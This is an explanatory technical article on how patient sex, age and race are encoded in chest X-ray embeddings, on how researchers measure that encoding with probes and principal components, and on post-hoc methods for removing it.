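# Sex, Age and Race in Chest X-ray Embeddings, and Methods for Removing Them After Training

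## Chest X-ray embeddings and three questions about bias

A chest X-ray embedding is a list of numbers that a trained neural network computes from one chest radiograph. Other software can then use the list instead of the image. For example, a simple statistical model can turn it into a probability of pneumonia or of fluid around the lungs. The list also contains information about the patient's sex, age and recorded race, although nobody entered them. *AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging* (Gichoya, Banerjee and colleagues, 2022) showed that networks recognise race from radiographs where clinical experts often cannot. Sex, age and race are protected attributes, which means that anti-discrimination norms cover them. A model with access to them may diagnose some groups of patients worse than others. One response is to compute the embedding as usual and then try to remove the attribute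 from it.

### From radiograph to embedding

A neural network for images takes in the brightness of every pixel and passes these numbers through a long series of layers. Each layer multiplies its inputs by weights, adds them up and applies a simple nonlinear function. Training adjusts the weights until the final output is useful. Glocker, Jones and colleagues (2023), in *Algorithmic encoding of protected characteristics in chest X-ray disease detection models*, describe the usual structure, in which a "backbone" of many layers produces a set of features, and a final prediction layer weighs and adds those features to give the probability of a disease. The backbone is also called the encoder. Its output is the embedding, and the model that takes the embedding as input is the head.

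An encoder f maps an image x to a vector z = f(x) with d coordinates. A linear head computes p = σ(w·z + b), where w holds one weight per coordinate, b is a constant, and σ maps the sum to a value between 0 and 1. A multilayer perceptron (MLP) adds layers between z and p, so it can capture patterns that no weighted sum can. The length d depends on the encoder's architecture. *Post-hoc Orthogonalization for Mitigation of Protected Feature Bias in CXR Embeddings* (Weber, Ingrisch and colleagues, 2023) uses vectors of 1,024, 1,376 and 2,048 numbers from three encoders. The coordinates are unlabeled, and none of them simply stands for heart size or for being female, so it is hard to tell by inspection what a head is using.

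An encoder is "frozen" when its weights no longer change. Training an encoder can take hundreds of thousands of radiographs, but training a head on top of a frozen one can take very few. *Risk of Bias in Chest Radiography Deep Learning Foundation Models* (Glocker, Jones and colleagues, 2023) describes results from an encoder that Google trained on more than 800,000 radiographs from India and the United States. After task-specific training on only 45 radiographs, a model built on this encoder detected tuberculosis about as well as radiologists did. For predicting outcomes after COVID-19 from 528 radiographs, keeping the encoder frozen worked better than adjusting all of its weights. Hospitals cannot adjust the weights themselves because Google has not published them. Instead, a hospital sends an image to a programming interface and gets a vector back.

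Researchers have a further reason to like the arrangement, since they can compute the embeddings once and run any number of experiments on the stored vectors. Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Encoding Versus Linear Use of Patient Characteristics in Chest X-Ray Foundation Models*, covered 24 patient attributes, ten findings and six encoders in this way, which makes 1,440 combinations. ("Foundation model" is the common term for a large encoder that serves many tasks.)

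Encoders differ in what they learn from. Supervised training teaches the network to predict a label attached to each image. XRV-DenseNet was trained this way, with one version using the disease labels of ChestX-ray14, a US National Institutes of Health collection. Self-supervised training needs no labels because the task comes from the images themselves. For instance, the network may learn to give similar vectors to two altered copies of one picture. RAD-DINO is a chest X-ray encoder of this type. Vision-language training uses images paired with text, typically the radiologist's report, and brings the vectors of matching pairs close together. CheXzero was trained this way.

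### MIMIC-CXR and CheXpert

Much of the evidence on bias in these models comes from two public collections of chest X-rays from American hospitals. MIMIC-CXR comes from Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston. *MIMIC-CXR-JPG, a large publicly available database of labeled chest radiographs* (Johnson, Pollard and colleagues, 2019) released 377,110 of its images, taken between 2011 and 2016. All the patients had come through the emergency department. *MIMIC-IV* (Johnson, Bulgarelli and colleagues, 2024), which describes the database of the same hospital's patient records, identifies this selection as a source of bias. The
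 second collection, *CheXpert* (Irvin, Rajpurkar and colleagues, 2019), contains 224,316 radiographs of 65,240 inpatients and outpatients from Stanford Hospital in California, taken between 2002 and 2017.

For the great majority of these images, a program written by Irvin and colleagues extracted the labels from radiologists' reports. The labels cover 14 observations: twelve pathologies, "Support Devices" (tubes, lines, pacemakers) and "No Finding". The program first searches the report's summary for phrases from a list that radiologists compiled. It then applies grammatical rules to classify each mention as positive, negative or uncertain, so "cannot exclude pneumothorax" counts as uncertain. Finally, it combines the mentions of each observation. One positive mention makes the label positive, and a finding that the report never mentions is left blank. "No Finding" is positive when no pathology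 is labeled positive or uncertain.

To check the labels, a radiologist read 687 of the Boston reports by hand. The program reached an F1 score of 0.973 for mentions of pleural effusion, which is fluid around the lung. (F1 is the harmonic mean of precision, the share of the program's hits that are correct, and recall, the share of real cases that it finds.) For "No Finding" the precision was only 0.382, but this probably makes the label look worse than it is. Precision falls when real cases are scarce, and the check deliberately over-sampled pathology, so only 30 of the 687 reports were truly free of findings, whereas the program assigns "No Finding" to a third of all studies. On 1,000 randomly chosen Stanford reports, the F1 for "No Finding" was 0.769, still the lowest of the 14 labels. This matters because much of the work on bias relies on that label.

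A label can also match the report but not the image. In *CheXpert Plus*, an enlarged release of the Stanford data, Chambon, Delbrouck and colleagues (2024) compared the original program's output with two sets of human annotations. The average F1 was 0.92 against radiologists who read only the reports, and 0.35 against radiologists who looked only at the images. The image comparison used only 154 cases, but the gap is far too wide for the small sample to explain. A model that scores well on these labels has learned to predict what a radiologist would write, and if radiologists tend to overlook a disease in some kinds of patient, the labels will omit it too.

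Papers also differ in how they treat findings that are labeled "uncertain" or left blank because the report doesn't mention them. Weber and colleagues count uncertain labels as negative. Kim and colleagues discard both uncertain and blank labels, which leaves few negatives for a condition like atelectasis (partial collapse of a lung), because radiologists seldom write that it is absent. The Boston labels include 45,088 positives for atelectasis and 937 negatives, and in the data that Kim and colleagues kept, 97 percent of the atelectasis labels are positive. Accuracy figures from two papers may therefore not be comparable, even for the same finding in the same hospital.

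Race data are messier. Patients at the Boston hospital report their own race, but in a single field, with no separate one for ethnicity. According to the MIMIC documentation, the hospital records demographics at each admission, so they may change from stay to stay. Kim and colleagues resolve conflicts by taking each patient's most frequent known entry, then group the entries into White, Black, Asian and Other. Several other studies keep only the first three categories. In the samples Glocker and colleagues used to study disease detection models, White patients account for 77 percent of the Boston scans and 78 percent of the Stanford scans, Black patients for 19 and 7 percent, and Asian patients for 4 and 15 percent. Samples limited to these three categories leave out patients whom the Boston field lists as Hispanic, who make up about 6 percent of MIMIC-CXR.

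The categories are also broad. In *Coarse race data conceals disparities in clinical risk score performance*, Movva, Shanmugam and colleagues (2023) found 26 finer groups inside four coarse ones at the same hospital, with Russian, Portuguese and Brazilian patients all under "White". They tested risk scores on 418,000 emergency visits. Performance often varied more within a coarse group than between coarse groups, and Brazilian patients got significantly worse predictions than White patients as a whole for all three outcomes. Those scores did not use radiographs, but *Coarse Race and Ethnicity Labels Mask Granular Underdiagnosis Disparities* (2023) reports the same kind of masking in deep learning models for chest X-rays. A finding that a model performs equally well for "Asian" and "White" patients can therefore miss disparities among the finer groups within each category.

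Even sex and age labels can be unclear or inexact. Feeney, Williams and colleagues (2025), in *Subgroup Validity in Machine Learning for Echocardiogram Data*, point out that the MIMIC documentation calls its binary sex field "genotypical sex" without explaining how genotype was determined. To protect privacy, MIMIC-IV lists every patient over 89 as 91.

### Measuring performance

Most studies report the AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It is the probability that a randomly chosen patient with a finding gets a higher score than a randomly chosen patient without it. A value of 1 means perfect ranking and 0.5 means chance. The AUROC is convenient for comparing models because it does not depend on a cut-off. But a hospital has to set a cut-off to act on a score, and then the errors at that cut-off are what matter. The false-positive rate is the share of patients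 without the finding whom the model flags. The false-negative rate is the share of patients with the finding whom it misses.

For "No Finding", these terms are reversed because a positive result means that the patient is healthy. *Underdiagnosis bias of artificial intelligence algorithms applied to chest radiographs* (Seyyed-Kalantari, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) therefore defines the underdiagnosis rate as the false-positive rate of "No Finding", the share of sick patients whom the model labels healthy. The overdiagnosis rate is the false-negative rate of the same label. The counts below are invented.

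| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Patients with disease | 600 | 100 |
| Of these, model outputs "No Finding" | 60 | 20 |
| Patients without disease | 400 | 100 |
| Of these, model does not output "No Finding" | 80 | 10 |
| Underdiagnosis rate | 60/600 = 10% | 20/100 = 20% |
| Overdiagnosis rate | 80/400 = 20% | 10/100 = 10% |

Pooling the groups gives an underdiagnosis rate of 80 in 700, or 11 percent, which largely hides the 20 percent rate in the smaller group B. The AUROC might not reveal it either. The model catches 90 percent of sick patients in group A with a 20 percent false-alarm rate, and 80 percent in group B with a 10 percent false-alarm rate. Both pairs of rates can lie on the same ROC curve, so the model may rank patients equally well in the two groups while the shared cut-off falls at a different point on the curve for each.

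Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues found this pattern in MIMIC-CXR. Underdiagnosis was higher among women, patients under 20, Black and Hispanic patients and people on Medicaid (public insurance for those on low incomes), while overdiagnosis was lower in these groups. They concluded that the models were selectively underdiagnosing these groups, since noise alone would have raised both kinds of error. Glocker and colleagues object that the groups in the test data also differ in age and in how common each disease is, which by itself shifts error rates. When they resampled the test sets to even out such differences, the disparity shrank but did not disappear.

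### Three questions

There are three questions about bias in chest X-ray embeddings. The first is whether a model can predict an attribute such as sex, age or race from the embedding. This is called encoding, and researchers test for it with a small model called a probe. The second is whether the diagnosis depends on that information. To test this, Kim and colleagues remove the attribute's linear signal from the embedding, retrain the head and measure how far the AUROC for a finding drops. They call this drop dependence. The third is whether patient groups get unequal results. A difference between groups is called a subgroup gap, and it can only be assessed for a specific performance measure. Much of the research on fairness in medical AI has assumed that encoding leads to dependence and that dependence leads to gaps.

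A made-up example shows how the links can fail. Suppose an embedding has two coordinates. The first reflects signs of disease and follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, centred on 1.5 in sick patients and 0 in healthy ones. The second is +1 for men and −1 for women, so it reveals the patient's sex. If half of the men and half of the women are sick, knowing a patient's sex doesn't help with diagnosis. A well-trained linear head therefore gives the second coordinate a weight of zero, and removing that coordinate doesn't change the head's predictions.

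If 40 percent of men and 10 percent of women are sick instead, sex becomes informative. The head raises every man's score relative to every woman's, and removing this information lowers the overall AUROC, so the diagnosis depends on sex. But the shift is the same for everyone of the same sex, so it doesn't change the order of patients within each sex, and the AUROC is 0.86 for both men and women. Although there is no gap in AUROC, the false-negative rate at a single cut-off is higher for women, whose disease is missed more often.

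A gap can also appear without any dependence. When half of each sex is again sick but the women's images are noisier, so that the first coordinate has a standard deviation of 2 among women, the AUROC for women drops to 0.70 even though the head still ignores sex. Subtracting sex from the embedding would not help them, because the problem is the quality of their disease signal.

A classifier can detect findings without relying on sex, even though real embeddings do not keep sex in a coordinate of its own. Glocker and colleagues illustrate this with coloured shapes: a classifier may use the same two features to tell blue from orange as to tell crosses from circles, but weight them differently, so that knowing the shape does not help predict the colour. In the embeddings of hospital X-rays from MIMIC-CXR that Kim and colleagues studied, a linear probe predicted sex with an average AUROC of 0.942,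 but removing the linear signal of sex lowered the AUROC for findings by less than 0.001 on average. *Detecting shortcut learning for fair medical AI using shortcut testing* also measures encoding and fairness separately, then checks whether they are correlated, so that an experiment can refute the supposed link between them.

### What "post-hoc" means

A developer who is unhappy with the answer to any of these questions can change the data, by collecting more images from a neglected group or rebalancing the existing ones. They can also change how the encoder is trained, for example by adding a penalty when the attribute is easy to predict from the features. Post-hoc methods apply a correction after the encoder has been trained. Weber and colleagues use orthogonalisation, which subtracts from each coordinate of the embedding the part that a linear regression on age, sex and race predicts.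 Other post-hoc methods leave the embedding as it is and adjust the head or the cut-off. Most of these corrections take little compute, since at most a small head needs retraining, and they suit a hospital that can use its encoder only through an interface and had no control over how it was trained.

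## How sex, age and race get into the embedding

An encoder can learn to represent a patient's sex, age or race without receiving them as labels only if the radiograph contains information about them. That information can come from the patient's anatomy, from diseases that are more common in one group, or from the way staff take the image. Training must also favour features that preserve the information, or at least not discard it. How accurately an attribute can be predicted from medical images varies widely. *A Primer on Causal and Statistical Dataset Biases* (2025) calls this subgroup separability, and reports AUROCs from 0.642 to 0.986 for classifiers trained on eleven combinations of medical image dataset and patient attribute.

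### Visible anatomy

Sex and age both change how a chest looks. In *Using Deep Neural Networks for Predicting Age and Sex*, Yang, Pan and colleagues (2021) trained networks on radiographs of 47,060 adults who came to a Taiwanese hospital for health screening, after excluding every image with signs of lung disease, injury, surgery or an implant. The AUROC for sex was above 0.99, and the age estimates were off by 2.1 years on average. Since the people in these images were healthy, differences in disease can hardly explain the result.

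The same study used heat maps, which mark the regions of an image that most influence a network's output. For sex, these were the breast shadow and the lower neck. For age, the regions varied with how old the person was. Among people in their twenties, they were the spine, the top of the breastbone and the first rib, whose cartilage is still turning to bone at that age. After 40, the heart and the aortic arch became more influential, and the aorta is known to widen and calcify with age. *Deep learning-based age estimation from chest X-rays indicates cardiovascular prognosis* reports a similar focus on the top of the mediastinum (the space between the lungs), the breastbone, the collarbones and the shoulders. These regions coincide with changes that anatomists had already described, although a heat map shows only where a network is sensitive, not which features it responds to.

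### Differences in disease frequency

An encoder trained to detect disease is meant to represent disease, and disease rates differ by age, sex and race. *Improving the Fairness of Chest X-ray Classifiers* (2022) reports that in MIMIC-CXR, 63 percent of images of patients aged 18 to 40 are labeled "No Finding", compared with 23 percent for patients over 80. The share is 43 percent for women and 37 percent for men, and 44 percent for Black patients and 35 percent for White patients. Pneumothorax (air outside the lung) is more than twice as common among White patients as among Black patients.

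For a yes-or-no label, the AUROC equals 0.5 plus half the difference between the two groups' rates. Knowing only whether a patient has the "No Finding" label would therefore separate the youngest patients from the oldest with an AUROC of 0.70, but Black from White patients with only 0.55, and women from men with 0.53.

Uneven disease rates also make the attribute useful as a clue. Let s stand for the visible signs of a finding y, and a for the attribute, and suppose that the signs look the same in every group once we know whether the finding is present. Bayes' rule then gives

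log odds(y | s, a) = log [p(s | y) / p(s | not y)] + log [p(y | a) / p(not y | a)].

The first term is the evidence from the image, and the second is how common the finding is in the patient's group. When the signs are faint, the second term can determine the prediction. The odds of "No Finding" are nearly six times as high for patients aged 18 to 40 as for those over 80, so training on this label rewards features that track age.

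The labels may add a difference between groups. *No Fair Lunch* (2023), a causal analysis of bias in medical imaging data, calls it "annotation disparity" when groups are diagnosed or labeled by different criteria. A stricter criterion for one group has the same effect on training as a lower disease rate in that group.

Sex, age and race are also correlated. In the MIMIC-CXR sample of *Algorithmic encoding of protected characteristics in image-based models for disease detection* (2021), 60 percent of Black patients are women, compared with 43 percent of White patients, and Black patients are on average two to five years younger than the other racial groups. An encoder that represents sex well therefore also represents some information about race, since sex alone would separate Black from White patients with an AUROC of 0.585.

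### Projection and equipment

Staff take frontal chest X-rays in two projections. In the posteroanterior (PA) projection the patient stands and the beam passes from back to front. Patients who cannot stand get an anteroposterior (AP) image, often from a portable machine at the bedside. On an AP image the heart looks larger, the shoulder blades overlap the lungs, and the collarbones lie above the tips of the lungs (Pereira, Rocha and colleagues, 2023, *Addressing Chest Radiograph Projection Bias in Deep Classification Models*).

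They also showed how an encoder learns such a property without being trained to. They trained a network to detect 14 findings in ChestX-ray14, then trained a second classifier to predict the projection from the network's features without changing them. The second classifier reached an AUROC of 0.993, higher than the network's AUROC for any finding. Projection helps predict findings in this dataset because 88 percent of the images with edema (fluid in the lungs) are AP and 85 percent of those with a hernia are PA. The network appears to have relied on projection, since it detected 90 percent of edema cases on AP images but only 52 percent on PA images.

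Projection can reveal a patient's sex, age or race only if groups differ in how often they get each projection, though, and these differences are modest. *Using generative AI to investigate medical imagery models and datasets* (2023) reports AP shares of 76 percent for White, 72 percent for Asian, 69 percent for Black and 66 percent for Hispanic patients. By the same calculation as before, projection alone separates Black from White patients with an AUROC of 0.535. In a ChestX-ray14 sample with equal numbers of each finding in every group, *Aggregate Accuracy Hides Diagnosis-Specific Failure in Medical Vision-Language Models* (2026) found that the AP share differed by 3.1 percentage points between the sexes and 5.8 across age bands. Networks can also predict age when all the images have the same projection. In *Age prediction using a large chest X-ray dataset* (2019), networks trained on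 one projection at a time explained 90 percent of the variance in age on PA images and 86 percent on AP images.

Projection is the most visible part of image acquisition, but exposure, beam energy, scanner model and contrast-adjustment software also affect the pixels. If a ward or clinic serves a particular population with particular machines, the effects of those machines on the image become correlated with that population.

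### What training rewards

Any stable property of an image may be useful to a self-supervised network. In contrastive learning, a common variant, the network is given altered copies of each image and has to match each copy with the other copy of the same image in a batch. If half the patients are women, features that reveal sex rule out about half of the wrong candidates. Sex, age and body build can all still be detected after cropping, rotation and changes of contrast. Another variant hides patches of the image and trains the network to predict their features from the rest. The thickness of the fat layer on one side of the chest then helps the network predict features of the other side.

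Training on image-text pairs exerts less of this pressure. Radiology reports do not routinely state sex, age or weight, and the reports on two normal chests can be almost identical even when the patients differ. *Exploring scalable medical image encoders beyond text supervision* (2024), the paper that introduced RAD-DINO, tested this idea on 60,100 MIMIC-CXR images whose reports noted no findings. Linear classifiers identified sex with 99.6 percent accuracy from RAD-DINO's embeddings, and with 75.1 and 86.0 percent accuracy from those of two text-trained encoders. The gap was also wide for body-mass index. The encoders also differ in image resolution and training data, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the training objective. However, the paper argues that resolution should matter little for such global properties.

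A network can probably encode some of this information without being trained on medical images. *The Impact of Preprocessing Methods on Racial Encoding and Model Robustness* (Sutariya and Petersen, 2026) cites a finding by Glocker and colleagues that race was encoded about as strongly in a network trained on ImageNet, a collection of everyday photographs, as in networks trained to detect a disease. General-purpose features such as edges, textures and brightness evidently contain a good deal of information about the patient, whether or not it helps with the task.

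### Race recognition since 2022

In 2022, Gichoya and colleagues trained networks to predict self-reported race (Asian, Black or White) from chest X-rays in MIMIC-CXR, CheXpert and a collection from Emory University in Atlanta. On unseen images from the same source, one type of network reached AUROCs between 0.97 and 0.99 for each group. On images from a different collection, AUROCs were between 0.91 and 0.98. Networks also recognised race in chest CT scans and in X-rays of the hand and neck, and somewhat less accurately in mammograms.

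They then tested the obvious explanations one by one.

| What the model could use | Collection | AUROC for race |
|---|---|---|
| Body-mass index alone | CheXpert | 0.55 |
| Disease labels alone | MIMIC-CXR | 0.54–0.61 |
| Age, sex, disease and body build together | Emory | 0.64–0.65 |
| Average brightness of different tissues | MIMIC-CXR | 0.50 |
| Images with "No Finding" only | MIMIC-CXR | 0.91–0.95 |
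| Images without the brightest pixels, to remove bone | MIMIC-CXR | 0.96 (Black patients) |
| Images, after training with equal disease distribution | MIMIC-CXR | 0.75 |

Degrading the images had surprisingly little effect on how well the networks recognised race. They still performed well on images put through a high-pass filter, which keeps fine texture and discards broad shapes, even when the radiologists on the team could no longer identify the images as X-rays. Performance fell at resolutions below 160 by 160 pixels, but remained above chance even at 4 by 4. When the team cut each image into nine squares, the networks in most cases did almost as well with a single square as with the whole image. Networks trained on images from a single hospital or a single type of equipment could also recognise race.

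These tests rule out body size, recorded disease and simple brightness as sufficient explanations. They are weaker evidence against a combination of many small cues, which Gichoya and colleagues thought might be partly responsible. In an idealised case where the cues are independent and follow bell curves, eight cues with an AUROC of 0.77 each would reach 0.98 together. The drop to 0.75 after balancing the diseases is also notable, but balancing shrinks the training set, which lowers accuracy by itself. The bone test removed only bright pixels, so some bone may have remained.

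Burns, Zaiman and colleagues (2023), in *Ability of artificial intelligence to identify self-reported race in chest x-ray*, reduced 298,827 radiographs to counts of pixels at each shade of grey, which removes all shape information. A model based on decision trees still distinguished race with an AUROC of 0.77. The counts depend on the patient's tissues, but also on exposure and image processing, so the result is consistent with either a bodily or a technical explanation.

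Studies of what the networks respond to have pointed to both anatomy and non-biological confounders. The 2023 study with generative AI found that the ribs, shoulder blades and vertebrae became more conspicuous as a classifier's score for "Black" rose. Its expert panel noted that average bone density varies among racial groups but also with age, which the analysis had not separated out. The study also identified the height of the collarbones, which depends on the projection. *RadDiff* (2026) introduces a system that describes differences between two sets of radiographs in words, and applies it to images that a classifier had confidently labeled White or Asian. The White set had more implanted infusion ports and more breathing tubes at a certain height, while seven of the ten leading differences for the Asian set described normal lungs. The paper goes too far in concluding that race recognition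 relies largely on non-biological confounders, because the system finds only differences that radiological terms can describe, and the classifier may not have used the differences it finds.

Lotter reported in *Nature Communications* in 2024 that acquisition parameters affect the recognition of race, and that mitigating their influence reduces underdiagnosis bias. Sutariya and Petersen list view position among the main factors he identified. According to *RadDiff*, acquisition can make the images of some racial groups look less abnormal, and a model trained on them may learn to overlook disease in those groups. This casts doubt on the assumption by Gichoya and colleagues that the Boston and Stanford hospitals imaged patients the same way regardless of race.

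Projection does not account for all of the differences in error. *Race and gender differences in medical imaging models* (2026) examined 117 chest X-ray models on data from both hospitals. It found a significant race difference in false-positive rate for 114 of them when comparing patients within the same hospital. The number fell to 102 when projection was also held constant, and to 88 when age was held constant as well. Part of that decline may reflect weaker statistical tests, since each added control leaves fewer patients in each group.

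A network trained to recognise race will extract far more information about it from the pixels than one trained for something else. When Sutariya and Petersen froze a disease-detection encoder and trained a race classifier on its output, the AUROC was only 0.64. Jabbour and colleagues had earlier obtained 0.66 from 1,296 patients by adjusting only the final layers of a network trained on other chest X-rays. Gichoya and colleagues suspected that mismatched labels explained Jabbour's low figure, but the earlier layers may also have already lost much of the information. Cropping the images to the lungs left the AUROC of Sutariya and Petersen's encoder unchanged on MIMIC-CXR and reduced it from 0.62 to 0.59 on CheXpert, so the cues are not mainly in the margins.

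Anatomy is an established route for sex and age, and disease frequency is another for age. For race, differences in disease, in age and sex, and in projection each account for a small part of the signal. The distribution of grey levels accounts for a larger part, but the cause of the grey-level differences is uncertain. Nobody has shown how these add up to an AUROC of 0.98. *Demographic Predictability in 3D CT Foundation Embeddings* (2024) also found race harder to predict than sex or age, and suggests that race is not represented as directly in the body. In August 2026, *AI alignment in medical imaging*, by Ma, Quinzan and colleagues, still described the exact mechanisms of demographic prediction as unclear.

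### Embeddings compared with radiologists

*Demographic bias of expert-level vision-language foundation models in medical imaging* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) compared how well a classifier could identify sex, age and race from an embedding with how well radiologists could identify them from the images. The team chose 480 MIMIC-CXR images with equal numbers of patients in each category of sex, age and race, and trained a linear classifier on the frozen features of CheXzero. Its AUROC was 0.92 for identifying women, 0.94 for patients aged 18 to 40 and 0.78 for Black patients. Three radiologists, each with more than ten years' experience in chest imaging, judged the same images. They identified sex fairly well, age much less well, and race barely better than chance.

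The comparison somewhat favored the classifier, which had learned from labeled examples. The radiologists got no practice and had to choose one category per image, which tends to give a lower AUROC than a graded score. Neither disadvantage is likely to explain the result for race, where the radiologists had almost no evidence to judge from.

Yang, Liu and colleagues also compared CheXzero with radiologists on diagnosis, using 666 CheXpert images with reference labels from radiologists. CheXzero was at least as accurate as three benchmark radiologists at detecting an enlarged mediastinum, pleural effusion and lung opacity, with AUROCs from 0.917 to 0.938. But its false-negative rate differed more between women and men, old and young, and Black and White patients than the radiologists' did. The paper reports p-values as small as 10⁻²⁰⁶ for this result, but they probably come from comparing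 resampled versions of the same test set and are weak evidence about the gaps in new patients. Only about 5 percent of CheXpert images show Black patients. If the test set is similar, it contains about 36 such images, and fewer with any given finding.

In the much larger MIMIC-CXR dataset, CheXzero wrongly labeled sick patients "No Finding" more often if they were women, Black, or between 18 and 40. The rates of this error for the youngest and the oldest women differed by around 20 percentage points. "No Finding" is also most common in these groups, so a model that uses group frequencies as a clue would make this error more often in them. A model that doesn't use them might do the same if disease in these groups is milder and harder to see.

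The paper proposes that the encoded demographics may explain the underdiagnosis, but its one intervention had mixed results. CheXzero diagnoses by comparing an image with a sentence such as "The patient has pneumonia". Adding the patient's sex, age or race to the sentence narrowed the gaps for lung opacity and "No Finding", but not for pneumonia. That more demographic information helped in some cases suggests that access to it is not the whole problem.

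## How encoding is measured

Researchers most often measure encoding with a probe, such as the linear classifier that Yang and colleagues trained on CheXzero's features. Others compare patient groups along the main directions in which embeddings vary, regress a model's predictions on the patients' attributes, or delete part of the embedding and check whether the attribute is still predictable. These methods measure slightly different things and can give conflicting results for the same encoder.

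### Probes

To build a probe, researchers run images through a frozen encoder, store the embeddings and fit a small model that predicts the attribute from them. They then compute its AUROC on patients outside the training set. A linear probe is usually a logistic regression. It has the same form as a linear head, σ(w·z + b), but predicts an attribute such as sex instead of a finding. For attributes with more than two categories, researchers compute an AUROC for each category against all the others and usually report the average. Age is harder to compare with other attributes because it is continuous. Kim and colleagues report an R² of 0.555 for age, so their linear probes explained about 56 percent of its variance. They also split the patients at the median age to get an AUROC they could compare with the one for sex.

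Askari and Golnari (2026), in *Demographic Encoding is Not Exposure*, averaged the embeddings of each patient's images and trained linear probes on 15,000 CheXpert patients. With RAD-DINO, the AUROC was 1.00 for sex, 0.90 for age band and 0.78 for race. With BiomedCLIP, a vision-language encoder trained on biomedical images and text, the figures were 0.89, 0.78 and 0.68. *The limits of fair medical imaging AI in real-world generalization* (2024) reports that disease models for eye and skin images also contain substantial demographic information.

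A linear probe can miss information that a more flexible one finds. *Fairness and Robustness of CLIP-Based Models for Chest X-rays* (Sourget, Restrepo and colleagues, 2025) compared three kinds of probe on MIMIC-CXR embeddings from six vision-language encoders. One was a k-nearest-neighbours (k-NN) classifier, which assigns an image the attribute most common among the images with the most similar embeddings.

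| Encoder | Sex: linear | Sex: k-NN | Sex: MLP | Race: linear | Race: k-NN | Race: MLP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MedCLIP | 0.59 | 0.71 | 0.94 | 0.67 | 0.55 | 0.75 |
| BioViL | 0.79 | 0.62 | 0.88 | 0.45 | 0.54 | 0.70 |
| BioViL-T | 0.65 | 0.56 | 0.86 | 0.54 | 0.54 | 0.67 |
| MedImageInsight | 0.98 | 0.82 | 0.97 | 0.78 | 0.62 | 0.80 |
| CheXzero | 0.75 | 0.65 | 0.93 | 0.66 | 0.53 | 0.69 |
| CXR-CLIP | 0.97 | 0.89 | 0.97 | 0.82 | 0.55 | 0.80 |

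The linear probe predicted sex poorly from MedCLIP's embeddings, but the MLP reached 0.94, so the embeddings do contain information about sex. The k-NN classifier predicted race poorly with every encoder, probably because distance weights all coordinates equally and most of what makes two radiographs similar is unrelated to race.

A more flexible probe does not always do better. In the comparison by Askari and Golnari, an MLP predicted race from BiomedCLIP's embeddings slightly less well than a linear probe did (0.683 against 0.704), perhaps because it overfitted. Because a better probe might score higher, a probe's AUROC is, apart from sampling error, a lower bound on how well the attribute can be predicted from the embedding. The choice of features also affects the result. The linear probe in the table predicts sex from CheXzero with an AUROC of 0.75, whereas Yang and colleagues got 0.92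 for the same encoder on images from the same hospital. They used the network's penultimate layer, which may explain part of the difference.

### What a successful probe leaves open

Gichoya and colleagues froze a disease-detection network, replaced its last layer with one trained to predict race, and found that the new layer worked. They concluded that such networks risk using race in their diagnoses. Glocker and colleagues, in their study of disease detection models, argue that this conclusion needs more evidence, because a successful probe is necessary but not sufficient for the attribute to influence the diagnosis. As in their example of coloured shapes, the original layer may weight the same features in a way that ignores race.

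To show how little a positive result establishes, they trained race probes on CheXpert embeddings from four versions of the same network.

| What the encoder was trained on | AUROC, White | AUROC, Asian | AUROC, Black |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disease labels, all patients | 0.78 | 0.80 | 0.78 |
| Disease labels, White patients only | 0.77 | 0.79 | 0.79 |
| Everyday photographs (ImageNet) | 0.77 | 0.79 | 0.78 |
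| Nothing (random weights) | 0.70 | 0.75 | 0.67 |

The second encoder was trained without images of Asian or Black patients, and the third was trained without any X-rays. The probe still predicted race about as well from their embeddings as from the main model's. Even an encoder with random weights preserved much of the signal. A probe's AUROC therefore reflects what the image contains and what the probe learns, as well as anything the encoder has learned. The results for sex were similar, with AUROCs above 0.90 for all three trained encoders.

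The team also trained one network on disease, sex and race together. Its average AUROC was about 0.17 higher than the probes' for race and about 0.07 higher for sex, so the encoder trained only on disease makes both attributes less accessible than they could be. Learning the attributes did not improve the diagnoses. The AUROC for "No Finding" on CheXpert was 0.86, compared with 0.87 for the network trained only on disease.

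Glocker and colleagues liken the probe to a diagnostic test with perfect sensitivity and unknown specificity. But the sensitivity is perfect only if the probe is at least as flexible as the head. A linear head's scores are weighted sums of the embedding's coordinates, so they cannot separate men from women if no weighted sum does. An MLP head on MedCLIP's embeddings, however, could use sex information that a linear probe barely detects. Kim and colleagues treat encoding as an upper bound on an attribute's contribution to the diagnosis, and measure dependence separately.

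### Comparing groups along principal components

Principal component analysis (PCA) finds the direction in which the embeddings vary most, then the direction at right angles to it that captures most of the remaining variation, and so on. These directions are called modes. Projecting an embedding onto a mode gives a single number, and the numbers for a group of patients form a distribution. The two-sample Kolmogorov–Smirnov test compares two such distributions by the largest gap between their cumulative curves:

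D = max over t of |F_A(t) − F_B(t)|.

Here F_A(t) is the share of group A with a value of at most t. The output is a p-value for the hypothesis that the two groups have the same distribution. Unlike a probe, this method involves no training on the attribute. In an encoder trained to detect disease, the first few modes should separate sick patients from healthy ones, so a difference between men and women along the same modes can suggest that sex and disease are entangled.

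Glocker and colleagues used this method in their study of Google's encoder, with 127,118 CheXpert radiographs from 42,884 patients. Their baseline was a DenseNet-121, a standard image network, trained on 76,205 of those radiographs to detect disease. They resampled the test set to even out race, age and disease prevalence, and drew 1,000 patients from each of three racial groups. They compared men with women, and each pair of racial groups, along the first three modes. All three modes also separated images labeled "No Finding" from those with pleural effusion.

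After correction for multiple testing, 10 of 12 comparisons were significant for Google's encoder and 4 of 12 for the baseline. Men and women differed along all three modes in Google's encoder and along none in the baseline. Because images of the same patient are not independent, the team repeated the analysis with one image per patient and reached the same conclusion.

The baseline nevertheless encodes sex, since a probe predicted sex from the same network with an AUROC above 0.90 in the team's earlier study. The first PCA modes capture only the largest directions of variation, and sex can be encoded in the others. According to the table in the preprint by Glocker and colleagues, the first three modes explain 48 percent of the variance in the baseline's embeddings and 33 percent in those of Google's encoder. (The text gives 53 and 37 percent, but those are the totals for four modes.) Sourget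 and colleagues also found no clear pattern by sex, race or age in plots of the first two components, although their probes could predict all three.

The test can also give a significant result when the difference between groups is small. With 1,000 patients in each group and no correction for multiple testing, a result is significant at the 5 percent level once D exceeds about 0.06. If both groups are normally distributed with equal variance, this corresponds to a shift of 0.15 standard deviations, and a classifier that used this mode alone would reach an AUROC of only 0.54. The count of 10 against 4 is evidence that sex and race are more prominent in Google's encoder, but it does not measure how much information about them either encoder contains.

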